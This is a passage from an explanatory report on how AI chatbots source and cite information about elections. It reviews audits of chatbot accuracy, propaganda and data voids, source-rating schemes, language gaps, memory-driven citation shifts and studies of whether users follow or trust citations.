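A cited page may also be AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, estimated how often this happens in ordinary use. They collected 712 questions about American politics, health and the environment. The 257 political and 175 health questions came from a public dataset of queries people had typed into AI search tools in the spring of 2025. They entered every question into the public versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and downloaded the text of each page the answers cited. They ran the text through Pangram, a detector trained on large numbers of human-written and AI-generated texts.

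Pangram classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. The share was highest for questions about the environment, so 16% isn't the rate for political answers. The figure also counts each page once, however many answers cite it, so AI-written pages could make up more or less than 16% of the citations a reader encounters.

Detectors make mistakes in both directions, but the finding doesn't depend on a perfect detector. If Pangram wrongly flagged 2% of human-written pages, an illustrative figure, and about 84% of the pages were human-written, those errors would account for less than two of the 16 percentage points.

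Interpreting the figure is harder. Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge that AI-generated text isn't always poor. An election office might have used a chatbot to draft an accurate page about postal voting, and the office would still be accountable for it. The Ballot Brief is worse because its errors suggest that nobody reviewed the output. A tracer who suspects that AI wrote a page should therefore ask whether a named person or organisation takes responsibility for it, and check the claim against the page's own sources.

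Publishers that block AI crawlers may make such pages more common in answers. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block these crawlers more often than sites containing misinformation do. A chatbot that can't access a newspaper's report on a candidate may instead use a site that doesn't block crawlers.

### State propaganda and data voids

Foreign governments have also published pages in bulk. Euronews (2025) reported that some chatbots in an August 2025 NewsGuard audit cited Pravda and Storm-1516, two Russian operations that create false news sites. One test question concerned Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament.

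One explanation is that the operators manipulated the chatbots by flooding the web with articles. Another is a data void like the one in the Icelandic test, where there was little reliable material for the search to find. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite Alyukov and colleagues (2025), among others, for concerns about how AI search tools fill such gaps.

If volume alone were enough, chatbots would cite propaganda even on subjects that reputable outlets cover thoroughly. If data voids are the main cause, chatbots should cite it mostly on obscure claims, including false stories too new to have been debunked. In a working paper described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. That supports the data-void explanation, but flooding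 could still play a role, probably working best where there are few other sources to find.

#### The NPR and NewsGuard test

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had actually shelled.

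An answer counted as a success only if it opened by correcting the falsehood, accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. Answers that met only some of these conditions counted as muddled, which NPR treated as a type of failure. On average, the chatbots succeeded about three quarters of the time, and all six recognised that the question about the monastery was misleading.

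NPR also compared AI answers with ordinary search engines, using a narrower definition of failure. A search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story uncritically, and an AI answer failed if it didn't challenge the story at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

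AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates to search results, so the chatbots' advantage doesn't seem to come from avoiding propaganda sites. It may come from how they used their sources. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT did part of the tracing for the reader by warning that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. State-aligned sites could still make answers worse, since Claude's unsuccessful answers cited them more often than its successful ones.

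When asked about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Looking for the article on Le Point's own website would have exposed the false attribution.

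#### How much better the results are

NPR's figures are fairly close to those from NewsGuard's own audits, although NPR's results sound much more reassuring. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), eleven chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January. In NPR's test, about a quarter of the answers failed or were muddled. The two tests used different claims, chatbots and scoring, so the difference doesn't measure progress. NPR also compared chatbots with search engines, and the comparison suggests that people checking a suspicious story with a chatbot aren't generally worse off than people using a search engine.

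The test probably also included few real data voids. NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every story, and a chatbot may have found those or similar fact-checks online. A false story about a council election in a small town might have none. The questions were also in English, and NPR cites a study in Nature in which models described China's government more positively in Chinese than in English.

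Google objected that the questions were rare and that many answers counted as failures offered useful context and links. Microsoft replied that its answers were grounded in search results and encouraged users to review the sources. The queries NPR shared with Microsoft stopped producing AI summaries afterwards, so anyone repeating the test should include new questions as well as the published ones.

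### Labels, approved lists and who decides

The most direct remedy is to show readers a rating next to each source. NewsGuard's browser extension does this. If ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS, subscribers see a score of 15 out of 100 and advice to "proceed with maximum caution". This takes the reader no effort, which is an advantage because the tip sheet helped so little in DeLuca's experiment.

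However, a site has no score until someone rates it. Novaknown reports that the Alaska Independent, one of the partisan publications in that state's Senate race, registered its website on 30 May 2026, five months before the election. A single score also can't reflect what an answer uses the source for. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* counts a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet as a flaw, yet TASS may be a good source for what the Russian government claims. One of the reviewers who flagged sources for Evrópuvefur made the same point about a partisan source.

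An approved list handles new sites better because it excludes them until someone has vetted them. In June 2026, NewsGuard launched a chatbot that answers only from 12,000 publishers its journalists have approved and pays those it cites (NewsGuard, 2026). Neither the Kalamazoo Beacon nor a Pravda site could get into its answers just by publishing more. But the list would also exclude an honest new local newsroom until someone reviewed it, and in some towns that newsroom may be the only one reporting on the race.

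Both remedies give the reviewer editorial power. This is especially concerning with NewsGuard, which now rates news sites, audits chatbots, sells labels for their answers and runs a competing chatbot. These roles don't make its ratings wrong, but they give operators a reason to want published criteria, an appeals process for publishers, and audits by someone without a financial stake.

Letting users choose the permitted domains, as Einarsson and colleagues suggest, would take that power away from the company. It would work well for a journalist who already knows which sources to trust. A voter in Kalamazoo would have to know that the Beacon isn't a newspaper before excluding it, and a committed partisan could allow only sites that support their side. Someone would also have to choose the default list for everyone who never opens the settings.

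The search engine's ranking and the model's selection already determine which sources voters see, under rules that outsiders can't inspect, so doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem. A chatbot could reduce the need for judgement by giving facts about ownership instead of a score. A voter would learn more from "Published by One Nation, which supports Republican Senate candidates" than from "15 out of 100", and anyone can check the ownership statement against the adverts and the site's footer. The operator could store the owner, the known funders, the evidence and the date for each domain, and show "owner unknown" for a site like the Beacon.

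Choosing which facts to show still takes editorial judgement. A chatbot that named the backers of the Alaska Navigator but not American Independent Media, the group behind the Alaska Independent, would mislead voters even if its labels were accurate. The operator should therefore apply one disclosure rule to every domain, including newspapers, unions, business associations and think tanks, and publish the rule so that people can point out where the operator has applied it unevenly.

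## Auditing a public chatbot before an election

A voter can learn about one answer by tracing its citations to their owners. Election officials and journalists also need to know how often a chatbot misleads people, which requires an audit. The auditor asks the chatbot a fixed set of questions, saves every answer with its links, and grades all the answers by the same written rules.

Several groups audited public chatbots before the American midterms of November 2026. States United, a nonprofit that supports state officials, tested ChatGPT and the AI summaries above Google's search results. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. Forum AI tested four chatbots on politics and other news, using standards it developed with former officials, economists and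 journalists. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports Forum AI's results for election questions.

| Audit | Answers | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 | 497 | Registration and election dates, six states | Errors in 6.9% (Google) and 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, early 2026 | 402 | Voting procedure and candidates, three states | Errors in 0% |
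| Forum AI, May 2026 | 12,542 | News, politics and consumer questions | Errors in nearly 36% of election answers; 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | 2,400 | Voting procedure and disputed claims, ten states, English and Spanish | 29% of English answers on procedure incomplete, outdated or wrong |

States United's two rounds add up to 899 answers, which a press release from States United (2026) rounds to "nearly 1,000".

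All three groups tested OpenAI's models, so differences between chatbots can explain only part of the range from 0% to 90%. Much of the rest comes from how each group designed its audit.

### Whose questions to ask

An auditor would ideally use questions that voters have typed, but those are hard to get. States United used standard questions, such as "When is the primary election in [state]?" De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 questions about voting procedure for each state and consulted current and former election officials to make them realistic. Eight of the 15 covered the state's own rules or recent changes to them.

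Experts are good at finding questions that expose serious errors. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 workshop where more than 40 officials and AI experts asked five models 26 questions. None stated that Texas bans campaign attire, such as a MAGA hat, at the polls.

Hard questions also raise the error rate. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, and they warn against treating their results as typical of the country. In Minnesota, for example, a 2024 law allowed any adult US citizen to witness an absentee ballot. Chatbots often still said the witness had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, and 7 of the 12 answers to that question were outdated or wrong.

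Google objected that NPR's questions were rare. That objection would also be reasonable here if someone used the result to estimate how often ordinary voters get bad answers. The individual errors are no less serious, though, because a Minnesotan who needs a witness may well ask that question.

Auditors can also miss a problem because of how they word a question. In Utah, mail ballots have a field for four digits of an identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of the 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check.

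An auditor should ask about the same fact in two ways. "Does the Harbour Party's rent cap cover private tenants?" includes the detail that matters. "What would the Harbour Party do about rents?" tests whether the chatbot mentions without a hint that the cap covers only social housing.

### Which product and which settings

De la Fuente and colleagues sent their questions to five of the six models through an API, with web search on and the location set to the relevant state. This method is fast and easy to repeat, but an API may lack the public app's instructions, filters and election safeguards. A company could fairly object that the test didn't cover its public app, especially since the Icelandic system cited different outlets in two similar set-ups. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that their June results may not fully reflect OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships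 with Democracy Works.

Meta offered no comparable API, so the team typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand and reset the chatbot's memory after each one. The team cautions that Meta's results can't be compared directly with the others.

States United tested the public products instead, using ChatGPT without logging in and Google in a private browser window. This is closer to what voters see, but the auditor can't control changes to the products. Around 2 February 2026, in the middle of the study, Google began replacing its written summaries of election questions with lists of links. The summaries had averaged 224.5 words, while the new format had nine words of text. The summaries returned on some days and then disappeared again.

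When the researchers asked Google AI about the change, its answer listed accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetize. States United treats these as the platform's stated reasons, but a model's output about its own product is weak evidence of what the company decided. An auditor should ask the company directly.

An affordable compromise is to run the full set of questions through an API and repeat a random sample in the public app. If the two sets of answers differ noticeably, the API results don't describe what voters see.

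### How many answers are enough

Suppose a local newspaper collects 170 answers from one chatbot and finds errors in 24 of them, or 14.1%. If each answer is an independent draw from the questions that the newspaper cares about, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.141 × 0.859 / 170) ≈ 0.052

where *p* is the share of answers with errors and *n* is the number of answers. The chatbot's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 19%. If a second chatbot has errors in 20% of another 170 answers, the newspaper can't conclude that it is worse, because the margin on the difference between them is about eight points. Halving the margin for one chatbot would take four times as many answers.

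Repeating questions makes the sample look bigger than it is. If the newspaper asked 34 questions five times each, the answers to any one question would tend to be right or wrong together. The effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of repeats and *ρ* measures how similar the repeated answers are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *ρ* at 0.5, an illustrative value, the 170 answers are worth only about 57 independent ones, and the margin grows to nine points.

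Asking a chatbot the same question more than once shows whether a voter would get the same answer twice. But to estimate the overall error rate, it is better to add new questions than to repeat the same ones more times.

De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once per model, state and language, which gave them 150 English answers on procedure from each model. Of these, 89% of GPT-5.5's answers and 84% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's were accurate and complete, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%, so they were almost certainly worse than both on these questions.

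If an auditor finds no errors in *n* answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For States United's second round, *n* should include only answers with text that could be wrong. The published percentages and link counts imply that about 160 of the 402 answers were only lists of links. That leaves roughly 240 written answers, so finding no errors would be consistent with a true error rate of just over 1%.

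### Who grades and what counts as failure

States United's researchers checked each answer against official state websites and marked it inaccurate if any verifiable claim was wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues used official sources to write a full answer to every question about procedure. A language model then flagged possible omissions and errors in the chatbot answers, and seven analysts graded them. Forum AI used AI judges, which it adjusted until they agreed with its experts' consensus 86% of the time. Using AI judges makes it possible to grade 12,542 answers, but about one verdict in seven may differ from the experts' consensus.

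The definition of failure probably affects the rates even more than the choice of grader.

#### Incomplete answers

States United's 0% figure counts only false claims, not omissions. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers. Arizona had at least nine candidates at the time, and more were still filing. Every name on such a list could be correct, but a voter who relied on it might never learn about some of the people running.

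De la Fuente and colleagues count incomplete answers as flawed, and these make up more than half of their 29%. About 16% of the English answers were incomplete or unclear, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate. According to the report, only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% in total, could seriously mislead voters. But its grading rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. By that definition, the 29% is the better measure of risk to voters, even though some omissions were minor.

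#### One error in a long answer

Forum AI fails an answer on accuracy if it contains at least one verifiable error, and many of the errors it found were small, such as a market date that was off by a day. Under this rule, long answers fail more often than short ones. If each claim has probability *e* of being wrong and an answer contains *k* independent claims, then

share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*

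If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 6% of answers with three claims contain an error, compared with 33% of answers with twenty. A chatbot that writes long news summaries could therefore look much worse than one that gives only a registration deadline, even if their claims are equally reliable. Auditors can avoid this by publishing the share of claims that are wrong alongside the share of answers that contain an error.

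Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. That figure is a maximum, so it can't be compared directly with the averages in the table.

#### Combining several tests

Forum AI's 90% failure rate is so high because an answer fails if it contains a factual error, leans clearly towards one party or cites a foreign state-controlled outlet. Readers can easily mistake the figure for the share of answers with factual errors.

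The published figures don't fully explain the 90% failure rate. Nearly 36% of election answers contained an error. Across all subjects, almost a quarter of answers failed on neutrality, and about 15% cited a state-controlled outlet. Even if no answer failed more than one test, these add up to only about 76%. Election answers must therefore have failed much more often than average on neutrality or sources, or the source test must cover more than state-controlled outlets. For example, Forum AI also tracks commercial sources, which appeared in over 45% of answers. Without separate election figures for each test, operators can learn little from the 90% about what to fix.

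#### Where the audits agree

Forum AI found factual errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. De la Fuente and colleagues also ranked OpenAI's model first and Google's second, with Claude and Grok well behind. The two teams used different questions and graders, so their agreement is better evidence about these chatbots in the first half of 2026 than either set of percentages alone. The findings may not apply to later models or other kinds of questions.

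### Scoring the sources separately

An auditor should score accuracy and source quality separately, because an answer can do well on one and poorly on the other. In the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, the two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, differed widely in their sourcing. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations on voting procedure but only 38% of Gemini's. Gemini also cited about three times as many sources.

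Having no sources was a much clearer warning sign. Only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, probably because the model hadn't searched the web. An auditor should therefore record whether the model searched, as well as which sites the answer cites.

States United sorted the 3,481 links in its second round by type. State and local government sites accounted for 41.5%, trustworthy nonprofits for 23.6% and Wikipedia for 12.3%. Wikipedia was most prominent in answers about candidates, and ChatGPT's answers about governor's races averaged 5.6 Wikipedia links each. Wikipedia can be accurate, but its volunteer editors may not yet have added a candidate who filed the day before.

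The researchers also recorded whether each answer directed the voter to the state's official election site. Fewer than half did overall, with 39.4% of ChatGPT's answers and 55.6% of Google's written summaries doing so. Both directed voters there much more often when asked for the nearest polling place, because they need the voter's address to answer that question.

This score fell to 0% for Google's lists of links because States United counted only recommendations in explanatory text, and the lists had none. Google had stopped telling voters which site to trust, but some voters could probably still reach an official site from the lists, which contained between 1.6 and 1.9 links to state government sites on average.

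The choice of questions also affects which sources a chatbot cites. De la Fuente and colleagues found no tendency to cite partisan sites, whereas NewsGuard found imitation local news sites in almost half of its test answers. Election offices publish pages about registration deadlines but not comparisons of the candidates' plans, so a chatbot asked about those plans may be more likely to cite partisan sites.

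#### The missing test of support

States United and de la Fuente's team classified the cited sites without checking whether each page supported the answer, so a high share of government links can be falsely reassuring. In Arizona, voters have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. Every model except Gemini gave the earlier law's deadline of five business days. An official page with the old deadline would support that answer word for word, so the answer could pass an entailment check and still cause a voter to miss the current deadline.

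States United cites a study commissioned by the New York Times, which found that the sources in Google's AI summaries didn't support the statements in 37% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. The study used general questions, so the rate for questions about voting procedure could be quite different.

A careful audit should give each answer separate marks for accuracy, completeness, the type of sources used and how well the citations support the claims. The auditor should also publish the answers and grading rules, so that a company can challenge individual verdicts and others can recalculate the results under a different definition of failure.

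### Language gaps in election answers

An audit done only in English can miss serious problems for voters who use other languages. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 71% of English answers on voting procedure were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. All six models did worse in Spanish, by 7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and more than 20 for Gemini, DeepSeek and Meta's Muse Spark. For the basic question "Can I vote by mail?", the share of complete answers fell from 77% in English to 42% in Spanish.

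About 64% of the overall drop came from incomplete or unclear answers. Spanish answers were about as long as English ones, but they more often left out a deadline or an accepted form of identification. Literal translation also caused mistakes, such as confusing polling places with county election offices. Analysts compared the pairs with the largest differences side by side to check that the graders weren't stricter in Spanish.

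ISD lists the smaller number of Spanish sources as one possible cause. But the models cited much the same mix of sources in both languages, so they may also have been worse at reproducing the sources' details in Spanish. An operator could test this by giving a model the same official page and asking for the answer in each language.

Fortune (2024) reported on an audit before the 2024 election that also found this gap. More than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones. The 2024 and 2026 audits used different questions and models, so comparing them doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed.

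### Finding the right source for same-day news

Election procedure is mostly settled in advance, but candidates withdraw and courts issue rulings in the last days of a campaign. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested how well chatbots handle events only hours old. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they used a model to write 25 multiple-choice questions from that day's articles on each of six BBC services: Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Turkish, French for Africa, and English for the US and Canada. Six models with web search each answered all 2,100 questions, giving 12,600 answers.

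The models averaged 88.1% on multiple-choice questions, and four scored above 90%. In a one-day comparison, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the models had to answer without a list of options. Voters don't get a list of options either, so the lower figures are more realistic.

The models ranked very differently than in the election audits. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 led with about 95%, and GPT-5 scored only 85%. Some of the models were earlier versions, but the difference also suggests that a chatbot can be reliable on voting rules and less reliable on breaking news, or the reverse.

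#### Why most errors began with retrieval

The researchers had three AI judges sort the 1,497 errors into types. In 38.8% of cases, the model had found too little relevant material or none. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the same subject with different details. Together, these make up 71.5% of the errors. Misreading the right source accounted for only 3.3%.

This suggests operators should improve the search before they improve the model, at least for new events. But the two are hard to separate, because the model writes the search query and chooses which results to use. The judges were unanimous on only 54.5% of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain. The multiple-choice format may also hide some misreading, because the correct wording is already among the options.

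An answer may be true even if it comes from a different source than the one used to grade it. The BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language sources put the figure at 10–12%. A model that found one of those English-language sources answered 10%, which was marked wrong because it differed from the BBC article. The model's citation could still support 10%, so someone who checked only that link would not notice the disagreement.

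#### The Hindi results

Every model was least accurate in Hindi. Accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi but often failed to find the relevant Hindi article. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, with 3.1% of citations. Aaj Tak, a mainly Hindi outlet, had 2.2%.

These shares are too small for Wikipedia to directly explain most of the Hindi errors, but they fit a broader pattern in which the search relies on English sources. BBC Hindi also published more local, transport and education news, which was harder for the models in every language, but the gap remained when the researchers compared questions on the same topic. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) adds that all queries came from servers in the United States, which may have increased the share of English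 sources. A chatbot might therefore do better for a voter in Delhi than it did in the test, so an auditor should run at least some questions from where the voters live.

The other four languages were within about two and a half points of English, so using a language other than English doesn't by itself explain the problem, and each language needs to be tested separately.

#### Questions with a false premise

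The team also changed one detail in some of the English questions so that they assumed something false. The four leading models tested scored between 88% and 96% on the normal questions but between 19% and 70% on the altered ones, where GPT-5 scored lowest and Grok 4 highest.

De la Fuente and colleagues found much better results with leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections. In English, the models refuted 91% of the claims. Most were well-known, controversial claims that journalists had already debunked, such as allegations of past election fraud. The models did worse on less concrete subjects. For example, only Grok refuted a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

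An auditor should include questions with false premises that are too new or too local for anyone to have fact-checked. For the Harbour Party, a good test would be "Why did the party drop its rent cap last week?" when the party has not dropped it.

### Fixing the search results

A live audit shows what answers voters receive but often can't show why. States United tested whether Google treats people differently based on their browsing history, using an account with a history of reading election-skeptic sites. The team collected all 79 answers for this account after Google had changed its format. Every answer was a list of links, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the account from that of the new format.

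In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave every model the same search results. He built a system with an open-source agent program whose search tool returned ten stored articles for each of five questions about the midterms. Three articles each came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth presented a false claim or conspiracy theory. The models could open the full text of any article but couldn't access the live web.

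Chatbots with a memory feature save facts about a user and add them to later conversations. Hagar tested the effect of adding one sentence of this kind, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." Each of six models answered every question ten times under ten conditions, for 3,000 answers in total. He shuffled the articles but kept their order the same within each matched pair of answers, one with a memory and one without. Any consistent difference within the pairs therefore had to come from the added sentence.

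#### What one sentence changed

When the memory included a note that the user liked a publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often. This could be good service, but the user may not know why the source was cited.

To measure political balance, Hagar subtracted the number of left-leaning articles among the first three citations from the number of right-leaning ones, and divided by the number of articles cited:

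balance = (right − left) / cited

The Republican memory raised this score by 0.125, about the same as replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one answer in five. A memory that the user was a Democrat moved the score slightly to the left, but the change wasn't statistically significant. A sentence about a houseplant on the user's desk had no detectable effect, so merely having a memory didn't cause the rightward shift.

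In another memory, the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. Adding this memory raised the share of answers citing the misleading article by 6.3 points on average, but the effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the article in 24% of answers without the memory and 54% with it, while OpenAI's three models never cited it. A model may cite an article to refute it, so a citation isn't necessarily an endorsement. This result is also less certain than the others because it depends on only five misleading articles and was less robust in Hagar's additional checks.

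#### What the fixed results can and can't show

NewsGuard's audit left open whether chatbots prefer left-leaning sites or cite them more because those sites publish more. The fixed results in Hagar's experiment help answer this because each side had three articles from rated publishers. Without any memory, all six models still leaned left in their first three citations, with balance scores between −0.10 and −0.36.

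This is better evidence of a preference, but the preference may not be political. For three of the five questions, Hagar couldn't find enough right-leaning articles among those that real chatbots had cited, so he added some from a separate search. The models may have passed over the added articles because those articles answered the question less well. To rule this out, a researcher could show the models the same text under different publishers' names.

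Hagar also didn't test the commercial apps that voters use, which have their own instructions and search engines and build up memories over many conversations. In real use, a memory could also change the search query, which might make the effect larger. The size of these shifts is therefore a poor guide to what happens in ChatGPT or Claude.

The operator of a manifesto chatbot can run a similar experiment on its own system. It already has the passages retrieved for each question, so it can give them to the model again and change one thing at a time, such as the language of the question or the order of the parties. If the answer about the rent cap omits "in social housing" only in Spanish, the fault lies in how the model writes the answer, because the search results were identical.

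## Whether readers follow the citations

Most people who get an AI answer don't open any of its links. Auditors are paid to open them, but a voter who gets an answer about the Harbour Party's rent cap has to decide whether opening one is worth the effort.

### How often people open a source

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew used software that recorded the browsing of 900 American adults, and analysed the 68,879 Google searches they made in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a source inside the summary in 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

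The 1% is approximate. Pew reran the searches in April and checked whether the next page each person had visited matched one of the first three links in the new summary. This method misses clicks on later links, but it also counts clicks on ordinary results that had the same link as one of those three. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, add that a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". The searches covered every subject, and many probably needed no checking.

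People clicked less when Google showed a summary, even after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the form of the query and for each person's habits, though the gap was smaller for longer queries. The adjustment matters because Google shows summaries more often for long queries and questions, which could otherwise explain the lower click rate.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, provide stronger evidence because they assigned people at random. They recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for those who didn't, a drop of 38%. With the summary, 72% of these searches led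 to no outside click, compared with 54% without it. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved alike. PPC Land reports that a June revision of the paper puts the drop at 39.8%.

These counts include clicks from anywhere on the page, so clicks on the summary's own citations didn't make up for the lost visits. But fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less checking. Opening a source is an extra step when there is a summary, but without one, people have to open a page to get a full answer, so they see the source whether or not they meant to check anything.

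There is less evidence on chatbots. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and did not mention the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to establish a general rate, but they checked strikingly few references given that their task was to judge accuracy.

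### What citations do to trust

Citations can make an answer more convincing even when nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. The citations were either pages that a Google search had found for the answer or random pages taken from other people's questions. Readers saw only a number such as "[1]" unless they moved the mouse over it to reveal the web address.

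Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five wasn't statistically significant.

The results for random citations are less clear. After adjusting for demographics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones. Random citations therefore scored only about 0.13 points higher than no citations. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, although Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increased trust.

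The gap between random and valid citations is also hard to explain, because people could tell them apart only by hovering, which they did for 9.8% of the answers with citations. Those answers alone could lower the average by 0.27 only if their ratings fell by nearly three points, but answers whose random citations people had checked still averaged 7.55, close to the score for answers without citations. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent, so it probably overstates how certain all these effects are. The experiment gives moderate evidence that citation markers raise trust, but little evidence about whether the citations' relevance matters.

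People gave lower ratings to answers they checked, but this doesn't show that checking lowers trust. The researchers didn't assign anyone to check, so people may have checked answers they already doubted. Finding a random citation didn't make people trust the chatbot's next answers less. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people use a chatbot to search for information, also found that people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to check its answers against other sources.

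Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers to political questions 0.31 points more than other answers, but were no more likely to check them. One possible reason is that people phrased political questions in line with what they already believed.

### Why more citations can win votes

People may also prefer answers with more citations. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 24,069 conversations in which users put a question to two unnamed models with web search. Users could then vote for the answer they preferred, and 12,652 votes came in. The researchers fitted a model of the form

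P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* + *βd*))

where *s* is the difference in the two models' general strength, *d* is the standardised difference in a feature such as the number of citations, and *β* measures how strongly that feature goes with winning. For citations, *β* was 0.209. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard unit ahead on citations would therefore win about 55% of the time instead of 50%.

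For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations had a *β* of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters seem to have rewarded both about equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

These are correlations, and longer answers have room for more citations and also won more often. The "irrelevant" group may include some good citations, since Leung and colleagues found that automatic judges often reject those, and this would bring the two figures closer together. But voters probably weren't opening the links and penalising the bad ones, because irrelevant citations would then have counted against an answer. A company that trains its model on votes like these could teach it to add citations whether or not they support the text.

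How often a chatbot cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy. Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on same-day news. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, and ranked third. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between citation rate and accuracy.

### What voters want from a voting-aid chatbot

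Voters say they want sources. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Kempermann and colleagues (2025) had 331 people in Germany use a voting-advice chatbot in the week before the 2024 European election, and interviewed ten of them afterwards. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o without retrieval and gave no citations. Nine of the ten wanted references, and one explained that "if you don't trust the bot, you can read it again". Others wanted to know what the model was trained on and whether the people behind the chatbot had a stake in the result. One suggested that an independent body audit and certify the chatbot.

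But few interviewees had questioned the chatbot's claims. One who disliked AI and had never used such a system accepted its recommendations until the interviewer mentioned possible errors. In the survey, 56% rated the accuracy of its account of the different political perspectives at 6 or 7 out of 7. These ratings measure how convincing the answers were, since participants had no sources to check them against.

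People who want references won't necessarily use them. The Wahl-O-Mat offers explanations along with its scores, but one interviewee "only ever looked at these percentages". The participants were younger and further left than the general public, and 88% had used the Wahl-O-Mat before, so less engaged voters might check references even less.

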